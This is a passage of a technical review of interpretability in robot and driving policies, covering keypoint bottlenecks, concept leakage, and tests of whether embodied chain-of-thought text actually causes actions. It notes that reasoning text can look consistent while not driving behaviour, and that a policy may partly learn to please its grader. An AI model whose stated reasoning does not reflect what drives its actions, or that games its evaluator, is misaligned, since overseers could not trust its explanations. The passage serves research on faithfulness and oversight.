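| Ball into bucket (real robot) | Diffusion | 100 | 0 |

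The paper's significance test uses the absolute difference between the two policies in each test scene, which would be positive even for two equally good policies that fail in different scenes. The real-robot result, no successes in 20 attempts against 14 and 20, hardly needs a test. A more useful control would be to freeze the second task's own encoder and train a new action-producing part on it, since freezing may itself cause some of the drop in performance.

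Wang and colleagues conclude that encoders trained this way take an active part in decisions. The swap supports a narrower claim, that training evidently determines which objects the encoder describes. The encoder borrowed for the bucket task came from a policy that only had to reach for the ball, so nothing in its training required it to record where the bucket was. Training makes that selection once for the whole task, whereas a policy choosing between two cups must decide again in each new scene.

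The saliency maps come closer to showing a choice within a scene. Given the same image, the encoder trained on the Spam task highlighted the box that the robot was reaching for, while the encoder trained on the mug task highlighted the mugs. In the ball task, the encoder highlighted the bucket only after the robot had picked up the ball. This encoder receives no joint readings, so it must have detected from the image that the robot was holding the ball. A keypoint from such an encoder could jump from the ball to the bucket when the robot grasped the ball, and its position would then show which step the policy had reached. But these are only example images, and the arm already moving towards the box may have caused the highlight there.

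Later experiments on VLAs provide stronger evidence for the same arrangement. In the causal analysis of π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, earlier layers appeared to select a target location and pass it to the action expert.

A keypoint of this kind can still control the arm. If someone moves the keypoint to the blue cup, the arm should follow. But the keypoint can't explain why the policy chose the red cup, because that choice happened in earlier layers. To find out where the choice happens, an experimenter can leave both cups in place and change whatever should determine the target, such as the instruction. If the keypoint jumps from one cup to the other, the choice happens before the coordinates are computed. If separate keypoints stay on both cups while the arm changes its target, the choice happens in later layers. If a policy receives the instruction only after the encoder, the keypoints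 can't respond to it, so only the second result is possible.

### How a coordinate can carry more than a position

Research on image classifiers has shown how a readable value can contain hidden information. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts a person can name, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and then predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. These networks have the same structure as a coordinate bottleneck, but with concepts instead of coordinates. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the framework extends easily to concepts with continuous values.

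*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested concept bottleneck models trained on knee X-rays with only one concept at a time. For one of the ten concepts, predicting severity from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80. A model that learned to predict the concept and severity together had an error of 0.44, even though it predicted severity only from its own estimate of that concept. With all ten concepts, its error was 0.42. The estimate of that one concept therefore carried nearly all the model's information about severity, most of which has nothing to do with the named concept. Researchers call this leakage. Training the concept and severity predictors separately gave an error of 0.79 for this concept, close to the error from using its true value.

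Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to estimate the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 and that it was a 5. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. The correct answers would allow 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent. The probabilities also reflect how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which gives some information about which digit it is.

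The same paper shows that when a bottleneck omits a concept the task needs, joint training can push information about that concept into the bottleneck's other values. In its experiment, the label depended on three concepts, but the bottleneck had values for only two. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a jointly trained model scored 0.999. Adding a spare value for the missing concept did not stop the leakage.

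*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the target, c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's value for it, and H is uncertainty. The formula gives the amount that the model's value reveals about the target beyond what the true concept reveals. For a robot, y would be the expert's action, c the cup's true position in the image and ĉ the learned keypoint. Random error in the keypoint doesn't count as leakage, since it reveals nothing about the action.

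A small shift in a keypoint could signal that the robot has grasped the cup. Suppose two keypoints lie on opposite sides of the red cup's rim, 10 pixels apart. At the moment of the grasp, the channel for the right-hand keypoint starts to put 2 per cent of its weight on the plate, 40 pixels further to the right. This moves the keypoint by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 pixels and widens the gap to 10.8. A later layer can subtract one coordinate from the other and use the wider gap as a cue to head for the plate. The cue works wherever the cup stands, and the shift is too small to notice in the drawing. A policy that receives the gripper's opening as input has less need for such a cue, because the opening usually reveals the grasp.

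Robot keypoints can pick up extra information. In the autoencoder of Finn and colleagues, some coordinates changed with lighting and camera exposure, but the researchers didn't calculate the leakage or establish that the controller used the brightness signal. A fairly simple test in simulation would be to replace the learned coordinates with the objects' true positions, corrected for any fixed offset. If success falls even though the positions are more accurate, either the policy was using something else in the learned values or it is struggling with unfamiliar inputs. Adding independent errors of about a pixel to each coordinate would test for a code like the one in the rim example, as long as the movement itself tolerates such errors.

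### Correcting the points by hand

*GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy whose keypoints a person can correct, which allows a fairer test of how useful coordinates are. For each demonstration, a person clicks on a few points in the first frame, and a tracker follows them through the rest. When the task is to place a ring over a pole, the two points are the lowest part of the ring and the base of the pole. The encoder learns to predict these points from the image. At the start of a new attempt, a user can click on the correct positions, and the tracker then supplies the coordinates until the attempt ends.

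The encoder computes a feature vector f for each point, and a linear layer converts it to a coordinate, p = Af + b. The part of the policy that produces actions receives f in the default version and p instead in the coordinate version. Both versions also receive the joint readings. The table gives success rates in per cent over three simulated tasks, with 90 attempts per cell. Both versions were tested with the target object outside its usual range, with coloured patches covering the tabletop, or with both changes.

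| Policy | Familiar | New position | New texture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, uncorrected | 83.3 | 55.6 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Default, corrected | 84.4 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 67.8 |
| Coordinates only, uncorrected | 84.4 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 38.9 |
| Coordinates only, corrected | 87.8 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 63.3 |
| Diffusion policy without keypoints | 67.8 | 45.6 | 54.4 | 28.9 |

In the coordinate version, a correction changes only the coordinates. With both changes to the scene, correction raised successes from 35 to 57 out of 90, which is good evidence that the coordinates help steer the arm. In the ring task with both changes, random errors of 8 pixels in the user's clicks lowered success by about 20 percentage points. On a real robot folding a towel on a table scattered with coloured blocks, correction raised the success rate by roughly 80 percentage points. The experiments count successes but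 don't record where the arm goes when someone deliberately places a point on the wrong object.

The default version is harder to interpret because a correction there does two things. It changes the position, and it replaces the feature vector with the shortest one that yields the corrected coordinate, A⁺(p − b), where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. Any feature vector splits into

f = A⁺(p − b) + r, with Ar = 0.

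The remainder r does not affect the drawn point, but the part of the policy that produces actions receives it. On the table with new textures, the uncorrected default version did much worse than the coordinate version (45.6 against 70.0 per cent), plausibly because r contains information about the table's appearance. If so, some of the gain from correcting the default version comes from deleting r rather than from moving the point. Deleting r without moving the point would separate the two effects.

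An ablation in the same paper suggests that a policy can depend heavily on r. During normal training, the policy sometimes receives f and sometimes the version without r, so it learns to work with both. When Murooka and colleagues trained it on f alone, it succeeded in 81.1 per cent of attempts in familiar scenes, but in only 25.5 per cent once a user supplied the points, even though a separate loss had kept f close to the version without r. The drop could be due to leakage, if r carries something the policy needs, such as the task phase, or the policy may have failed because the vectors were unlike any it had trained on. Keeping p but copying r from another moment of a run would help to decide between these explanations, because the copied r would itself be realistic.

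### Routes around the point

Keypoint coordinates can be accurate and free of hidden information even when the policy bases its actions on other inputs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as leakage because they let information reach the prediction directly. In robots, the usual candidates are joint readings, a wrist camera, and the appearance vectors that accompany the keypoints. The LIBERO-Plus results have already shown how much a wrist camera can contribute when the main view fails.

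Murooka and colleagues measure this more directly by correcting only some of the points. The table shows results for the ring task when both the position and the texture are new, with 30 attempts per row.

| Points in the policy | Points corrected | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ring only | 16.7% |
| 2 | Pole only | 56.7% |
| 2 | Both | 83.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 46.7% |
| 4 | All | 96.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 16.7% |
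| 6 | 4 | 50.0% |
| 6 | All | 80.0% |

The uncorrected points still influence the arm. Correcting the pole helps more than correcting the ring, probably because the pole is the object the researchers moved. Uncorrected points from a second camera also influence the arm. In a policy with a front and a right-hand camera, correcting only the front camera's points led to success in 43.3 per cent of attempts, and correcting both cameras' points led to success in 80.0 per cent.

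If someone edits one keypoint and the arm still reaches for the red cup, the policy may be using another keypoint or another camera to locate the cup. Ruling that out requires editing all of these sources together.

It is harder to judge how much the joint readings contribute, because every version feeds them to the part of the policy that produces actions, and the paper doesn't test them separately. One test would be to keep all the coordinates fixed and substitute joint readings from a different attempt. Some change in the arm's movement would be legitimate, since the correct movement depends on where the hand is. It would be a warning sign if the arm continued along the other attempt's path regardless of the coordinates.

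### A Pong agent that watched its opponent

The clearest success for readable coordinates comes from video games. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). An extraction program supplies each object's position and other properties, and fixed functions compute relations such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to play from these values. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree that plays in its place, so a person can read the exact comparisons behind each move.

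In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and it largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball are more than 99 per cent correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent's score dropped to the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks trained on the game's images failed in the same way, although their importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing. Once the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs, the agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

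Here the agent's decisions were based on the coordinates, and reading them revealed that it was relying on the wrong object. A robot policy could make the same mistake by finding the cup from the plate's position. But unlike most robot policies, SCoBots take their coordinates from the game's memory, and no image reaches the decision tree by another route. Coordinates taken from memory can't drift onto a background texture or acquire a hidden code during training. The researchers added 3-pixel position errors and a 5 per cent chance of missing an object, and agents with a neural network in place of the tree still learned well in all games except Kangaroo. However, these random errors test robustness and provide little evidence about leakage.

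### An audit for the red cup

For the cup task, three edits to a trained policy can detect most of these problems. An experimenter moves, freezes, and removes the coordinate, recording the predicted action after each edit. "The coordinate" here means every point that follows the red cup, in every camera. The table shows the expected results in the simplest cases.

| What the coordinate does | Move it to the blue cup | Freeze it and slide the red cup | Replace it with its average |
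|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the cup's position | Arm goes to the blue cup | Arm goes to the red cup's old place | Arm goes to one place wherever the cup is |
| Marks a fixed spot on the table | No change, or one unrelated to the cups | Arm finds the red cup or repeats a memorised path | No change |
| Carries position and a hidden task phase | Arm goes to the blue cup but may skip or repeat a step | Arm goes to the old place and may not move on to the plate | Arm misses the cup and may confuse the steps |
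| Accompanies another route | Arm goes to the red cup | Arm finds the red cup | Little change |

Moving all the red cup's points by the distance between the two cups preserves the spacing between the points and any signal it carries. Repeating the edit with slightly different spacing tests for such a signal. As with copied activations, the runs being compared need the same starting noise.

If the arm still finds the cup after the keypoint coordinates are edited, the next step is to freeze the other inputs one at a time, starting with the wrist camera, to find which one supplies the cup's position. The joint readings need a separate check because they change as soon as the arm moves. The first predicted action shows the effect of the edit before the arm moves, and a full attempt shows whether the arm later corrects itself.

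To remove a keypoint, the experimenter has to replace its coordinates with stand-in values, because spatial softmax can't mark a point as absent. The point's average coordinates over the training scenes are a reasonable choice, as are its coordinates from another scene chosen at random. Doing the same to a point that should be irrelevant shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance itself.

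Suppose sliding the red cup 5 cm to the left normally shifts the end of the planned reach by 4.8 cm. If the policy receives the new coordinate with the old image, the endpoint shifts by 3.6 cm, so 75 per cent of the effect passes through the coordinate. The other 1.2 cm is the direct effect of the image with the coordinate at its new value. If the coordinate stays at its old value, the new image might shift the endpoint by only 1.0 cm, because the two inputs interact.

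The three edits can't show whether the encoder has already chosen the red cup, because they give the same results whether the coordinate reflects that choice or only the cup's position. Testing this requires a fourth recording in which the cups stay in place and the instruction changes to the blue cup. The experimenter then notes whether the point moves, the arm moves, or both.

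## Boxes, points and reasoning text produced before the action

Some policies generate a readable output before they move the arm. In the cup task, such a policy might write text that names the red cup, gives the corners of a box around it, and states that the hand should move left and down. Every item in this text has a label, unlike a learned keypoint. However, a correct box around the red cup does not show that the arm moves there because of the box.

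### Embodied chain-of-thought

In embodied chain-of-thought reasoning, a VLA generates text about the task and the scene before it generates the action. According to *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), the text can include a plan, the current subtask, a direction of movement, the gripper's position in the image and boxes around objects. For the cup task, it might read: "Plan: reach for the red cup, lift it, put it on the plate. Subtask: reach for the red cup. Movement: left and down. Gripper: (260, 190). Red cup: (185, 270) to (235, 330)."

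Researchers usually get the training text by running other models over recorded demonstrations. The policy learns to predict the text and then the action, one token at a time. At run time it has to write the text itself, which is slow. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each step took about five seconds on a single graphics card, because the text typically runs to hundreds of tokens and the action to about seven.

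### Why the text is not a bottleneck

Write o for the robot's observation, including the image, and z for the text. The policy's output then factorises as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The second factor still contains o, so the image can affect the action directly as well as through the text. Training doesn't rule this out. If a policy can work out the text from the image and the instruction, then for every function that uses the text to choose the action, another function ignores the text and chooses the same action, so both have the same training error.

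However, the training labels can include information that isn't in the image. A labelling program often has access to the recorded movement, so "left and down" may reveal which side of the blue cup the demonstrator was about to pass. The movement text can therefore help the policy predict the demonstrated action during training. A box around the red cup doesn't help in this way, because the policy can already find the cup in the image.

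If the image were hidden from the policy once the text was complete, all visual information about the scene would have to pass through the text. Few robots could work that way, because the corners of a bounding box don't give the angle of a cup's handle or its distance from the camera.

### PEEK: drawing the points on the image

*PEEK*, by Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, uses predicted points to change what the policy sees. A separate vision-language model receives the image and the instruction and outputs two lists of points. One list traces the gripper's future path, and the other marks the places that matter for the task. A program draws the path on the camera image as a red line, then blacks out everything except squares around the marked points, each with sides 8 per cent of the image's size. The policy receives this altered image instead of the original.

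If the separate model leaves the red cup outside every square, the policy can't see it. The mask therefore limits the direct effect of the image by design, which reasoning text doesn't do. The limit is partial, because the squares show the original pixels and the policy also receives the instruction and its joint readings. If both cups are visible, the policy can ignore the red line and use the instruction to choose a cup, much as another policy might ignore its reasoning text.

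Each query to the separate model takes four to six seconds, so the program reuses the same line and squares for several steps while new camera images arrive. If someone slid the red cup out of its square during that time, the policy would not see it until the next query.

Zhang and colleagues ran 535 real-robot attempts across all the methods they compared. Their method raised the success rates of π0 and ACT by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and that of a 3D policy trained only in simulation by a factor of 41.4. The 3D policy alone must therefore have succeeded less than 2.5 per cent of the time, so the large factor reflects its low starting rate more than a high final one. These totals don't separate the effect of the line from that of the mask.

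### A formal condition for faithful reasoning

The distinction between useful and faithful reasoning by Foutter and colleagues comes with a formal condition. Their setting is driving. The policy writes a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃, such as "yield" with "lane keeping", and then outputs 24 waypoints as the action a. For the text to mediate the action, overwriting any step z_k with another value z′_k must give

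p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z_<k) = E[p(a | z_K)]

Here "do" marks a deliberate overwrite, z_<k stands for the earlier steps, and z_K is the last step, in this case the manoeuvre. The average runs over the later steps that the policy would generate from z′_k. The observation o doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so once the manoeuvre is fixed, the image must have no further influence on the path.

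Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for a good driver. The words "yield" and "lane keeping" don't specify how sharply the lane bends, so the waypoints have to depend on the image too. A more practical requirement would be that the text determines which manoeuvre the car performs, while the image determines the exact path. For the robot arm, the text would determine which cup to fetch, and the image would guide the fingers to its rim.

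Foutter and colleagues consider overwriting the text impractical as a training objective, so they use consistency instead. They check five pairs:

- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs agree. They argue that faithfulness requires this consistency, because no pair should conflict if each step follows from the one before it. But consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a policy can write a sensible account and then compute the action without using it. For example, a robot that writes "reach for the red cup on the left" and then replays a memorised reach to the left passes every check.

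The argument that consistency is necessary for faithfulness assumes that faithful text must have its ordinary meaning. A car that turned left whenever its text read "turn right" would satisfy the equation, since the text would fully control the path, but it would fail the consistency check.

### Better driving without better explanations

Foutter and colleagues tested whether reasoning and driving improve together by comparing two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, on 200 samples. One version had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the other had received further reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured how far each predicted path was from the recorded one.

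The later version's sideways error fell most reliably when its explanation also improved, but its paths often improved when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The 200 samples were split into six categories, so some categories must be small, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between explanations and paths inconclusive.

Even a clear result would not have shown that the model ignores its text. Suppose both versions write "yield to the cyclist", but only the later one has learned how early to brake. The later version's path would be better although its explanation is the same, and the text may still control the decision to brake in both versions.

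### Pinocchio: training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs. They collected 40,000 driving examples, some with deliberately corrupted reasoning, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent.

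A driving policy then received a reward for accurate paths and for reasoning that the critic judged consistent. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. All numbers except the trajectory error are percentages of outputs that Gemini judged consistent.

| Training | Trajectory error | Whole trace | Scene text fits image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
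|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Reward using swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

The paper's headline gains in faithfulness of 4 and 18 per cent are percentage points, the differences between a score of 61.4 and scores of 57.5 and 43.4. They measure consistency between the text and the path, which isn't direct evidence that the text causes the path. The reward can rise because the path follows the text more closely, or because the text better predicts a path that the policy would have chosen anyway. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the results, so the policy may partly have learned to suit Gemini's judgement.

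The reward for the "swapped reasoning" policy tested the reasoning by replacing it with text from stored examples, yet the policy's consistency was about the same as with a reward for accurate paths alone. A consistency score can't show whether that training made the path depend more on the text.

In a further test, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. A policy succeeded if its reasoning recognised the hazard and its path responded for that reason. The Pinocchio policy succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo in 4.6 per cent, which is the reported 1.6-fold improvement. These percentages correspond to about 5 scenes and 3 scenes, a difference that chance could easily produce.

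The Pinocchio policy's path responded to the hazard in about 21 of the 66 scenes, and its reasoning responded in about 12. Both responded in 5 scenes, and about 4 would be expected if the two were independent. In most of the scenes where the path responded, the reasoning gave no matching explanation, which suggests that the image affected the path without going through the text. However, the painted images were unlike anything in training, and the policy may behave differently on ordinary roads.

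### Stopping the reasoning early

Duan and colleagues tested a robot arm's dependence on its text more directly. They let the policy generate only the first i of its N reasoning steps and then forced it to output an action, A_i. They compared this with the action A that follows the complete text:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

Duan and colleagues call their measure action faithfulness. It adds up the absolute differences between the components of two actions, one produced after the full text and one produced when the text is cut short. If the policy would move the hand 3 cm to the left after the full text but 1 cm to the left when stopped after the plan, that component adds 2 cm to the score. They interpret a large score as a sign that the action depends on the missing steps.

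They applied the measure to the original policy and to their faster version, which reuses text from the previous time step to generate all the reasoning steps in parallel. The two versions had similar scores for most steps. A third version, which updates its text in the background while the arm keeps moving, generally scored lower. In all three versions, the score was notably low when the policy had generated no reasoning, meaning that the action without the text was close to the action with the full text.

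That last result is odd if the score measures reliance on the text, since removing all of the text should then have the largest effect. Duan and colleagues suggest that it comes from OpenVLA, the model their policy was built on, which had learned to act without reasoning. The format of the input may therefore affect the action as much as its content does. Their fine-tuning always included the full text, so some of the change in the action may be a reaction to the unfamiliar format of a text that breaks off halfway.

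A low score is ambiguous too. If the policy would choose the red cup with or without its reasoning text, cutting the text short changes nothing, but replacing "red" with "blue" in the text might still redirect the arm. Like the layerwise action readout of Jiang and colleagues, the score also does not measure the direction of the change.

The faster versions also provide some evidence, because they combine a new image with older text. Average success over four LIBERO suites was 70.3 per cent for the original policy, 80.0 per cent with reused text and 77.5 per cent with background updates, so old text evidently did little harm. On average, only 8.4 per cent of the plan changes from one step to the next anyway. Positions change faster, and background updates did lower success on LIBERO-Object from 83 to 75 per cent. That drop is only 8 attempts in 100, which is weak evidence that the arm needed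 up-to-date boxes.

### Reasoning that helps without being written

Learning to produce boxes, points or reasoning text can improve a policy even if it never produces them at run time. To draw a box around the red cup, the network has to locate the cup, and the part that produces actions may be able to use this internal estimate of the location directly. In that case, the box and the movement both depend on the same estimate, so they will usually agree, but editing the box would not change the movement.

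Chen and colleagues tested several ways of training with the same reasoning text. In reasoning dropout, some training examples include the text before the action and others omit it, so the policy learns to act with or without it. In pre-training, the policy first learns to write the text, then learns only to act. In scaffolding, the policy receives the text as input during some of the training but doesn't learn to write it. Another version adds meaningless tokens to test whether any benefit comes from the extra computation.

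The table shows success rates in per cent. LIBERO-90 is a set of 90 simulated tasks, and its results are averaged over three levels of difficulty, with 13,500 attempts per policy. The Bridge tests used a real robot and more varied training data, with 111 attempts per policy.

| Training | Reasoning text at run time | LIBERO-90 | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full embodied chain-of-thought | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
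| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3 | not tested |
| Meaningless tokens | No | 63.4 to 63.9 | not tested |

On LIBERO-90, the dropout policy did as well without text as the full method did with it, so the improvement over training on actions alone must come from what the network learned during training. A longer input doesn't explain the improvement, since the meaningless tokens made performance worse.

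Switching the text on did improve performance on Bridge, where the dropout policy without it scored 17 points lower than the full method, mainly because it picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the text in LIBERO-90 varies so little that the policy can absorb it completely. The Bridge result is better evidence that the arm uses the text. But in some of the paper's examples, the policy wrote incorrect or invented details and still completed the task, so those details can't have been essential to the movement.

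On LIBERO-90, the dropout policy did well whether or not it wrote its text. The text could still influence the policy's actions when it is present, even though the policy can manage without it.

### Which parts of the text improve control

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trained policies to write one or more kinds of reasoning before the action and tested them on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with new object categories, textures and indirect instructions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a policy that writes no reasoning, which scored 19.0 per cent without pre-training and 25.2 per cent after pre-training on Bridge.

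| Text the policy learned to write | No pre-training | Pre-training on Bridge | Pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Direction of movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Path of points | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only the movement and the path of points helped on their own. Both nearly restate the action, which makes them useful for training but less useful as explanations, since "left and down" doesn't show which cup the policy has chosen. Boxes would show more about that choice, but they didn't help on their own, even with nearly exact labels from the simulator.

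The boxes for Bridge came from object detectors, and their positions shifted between similar frames. These boxes harmed the policies, possibly because the policies predicted bad boxes and used them when acting, or because learning from bad labels damaged the features that text and action share. Dropout removed most of the harm, which fits either explanation.

The paper's final model, ERVLA, is trained on reasoning text with dropout and writes no reasoning at run time. It scored 86.9 per cent on LIBERO-Plus and 53.2 per cent on VLABench, compared with 70.8 and 40.9 per cent without the reasoning text in training, so the text contributed a lot. But π0.5 reached 85.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus in the same comparison, so training on this text isn't the only way to reach such scores.

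Policies that wrote their text before acting got worse with more reasoning data. Pre-training on Bridge alone raised the success rate on familiar VLABench tasks by 1.0 point compared with no pre-training, but adding three more datasets left it 3.6 points below that baseline. The paper attributes the decline to errors in the text carrying over into the action. If that is right, the decline suggests that these policies use their text, though the added datasets may also have suited the benchmark less well.

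### ARC: contradicting the text

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, studied the same problem in π0.5. They fine-tuned it to use either embodied chain-of-thought text or short subtask descriptions, and found that the action expert's attention was mostly on the image, with little on either kind of text. They acknowledge that attention weights are limited evidence of whether the policy uses the text. They suspect a shortcut, because the policy can usually predict this kind of text from the image and instruction it already has.

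The proposed remedy begins by changing the reasoning text so that each trace includes the relevant facts, why they matter, the effect the robot should bring about, the next action, what to avoid and how far the task has progressed. For the cup task, a trace might include: "The red cup is upright and the gripper is open. Closing the fingers around the rim will allow the robot to lift it. Move left and down without touching the blue cup." A labelling pipeline produced such traces for about 75,000 recorded episodes.

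With these traces, the action expert attended more to the text, but it may not have been using the words. Text tokens in this design can attend to the image, so they may carry visual information, as the full stop and the word "The" did in MolmoAct2.

Stronger evidence comes from a behavioural test in which π0.5, trained only on correct traces, was given a conflicting trace for the same image. Its predicted actions changed little. The test amounts to replacing z while keeping the image, so the result suggests that the mediated effect was small even with the improved text.

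The researchers therefore replaced about 5 per cent of the training traces with ones that contradict the demonstrated action. For these examples, they added the loss

L_cf = E[max(0, m − d)²]

where d is the average absolute difference between the predicted action and the demonstrated one, and m is a margin. With m = 0.2, an action that stays within 0.05 of the demonstration incurs a loss of 0.15², or 0.0225. An action that differs by 0.2 or more incurs none.

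This loss penalises a policy for ignoring the text but doesn't teach it to follow the text. If the target in the contradictory trace is the blue cup, moving the hand straight up avoids the penalty just as well as reaching for the blue cup. A policy could learn to detect that its text and image disagree and then do something else. We would need to record where the arm goes to check whether the policy had learned the meaning of the text.

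Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world-action model in the same study, already produced different actions under conflicting traces without the extra loss, and adding the loss brought no measurable gain. Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggest this is because its language component is larger, with 8 billion parameters compared with 2 billion in π0.5. The two models also differ in how text reaches the part that generates actions, so size may not be the reason.

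The full method raised success on a set of simulated reasoning tasks by 46.8 percentage points for π0.5 and by 50.0 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. On a real robot, π0.5 gained 82.2 points. These large improvements combine the effects of the new traces and the fine-tuning, and they are stronger evidence that the reasoning is useful than that it is faithful.

### Moving a predicted box to the other cup

The experiments described here remove the text, delay it, contradict it or change the image. None moves a predicted box from one object to another and records where the arm goes. The keypoint corrections by Murooka and colleagues are similar, but in those the user moves the points to the correct place.

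Editing a box in a text raises a difficulty that editing a single keypoint doesn't. If someone moves the box to the blue cup but leaves "red cup" and "left and down" in place, the text contradicts itself and the arm's response is hard to interpret. Under Foutter and colleagues' condition, the policy should regenerate everything after the edit. Suppose the edited text names the blue cup. If the policy then writes "right and down" and the arm moves right, the choice passed through the text. If the policy still writes "left and down", the image or the instruction has overridden the edit before the action begins.

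The instruction also complicates the test. A policy told to fetch the red cup arguably should disregard text that names the blue one, just as it should recover from its own mistakes. An instruction that allows either choice, such as "put a cup on the plate", avoids this conflict. The experimenter lets the policy write its text, replaces the chosen cup's name and box with those of the other cup, and lets the policy continue. If the arm switches cups with the text across many scenes, whichever cup the policy first chose, the text controls the choice of target. The same test would work for PEEK if the experimenter redrew the red line to the other cup and left both cups visible.
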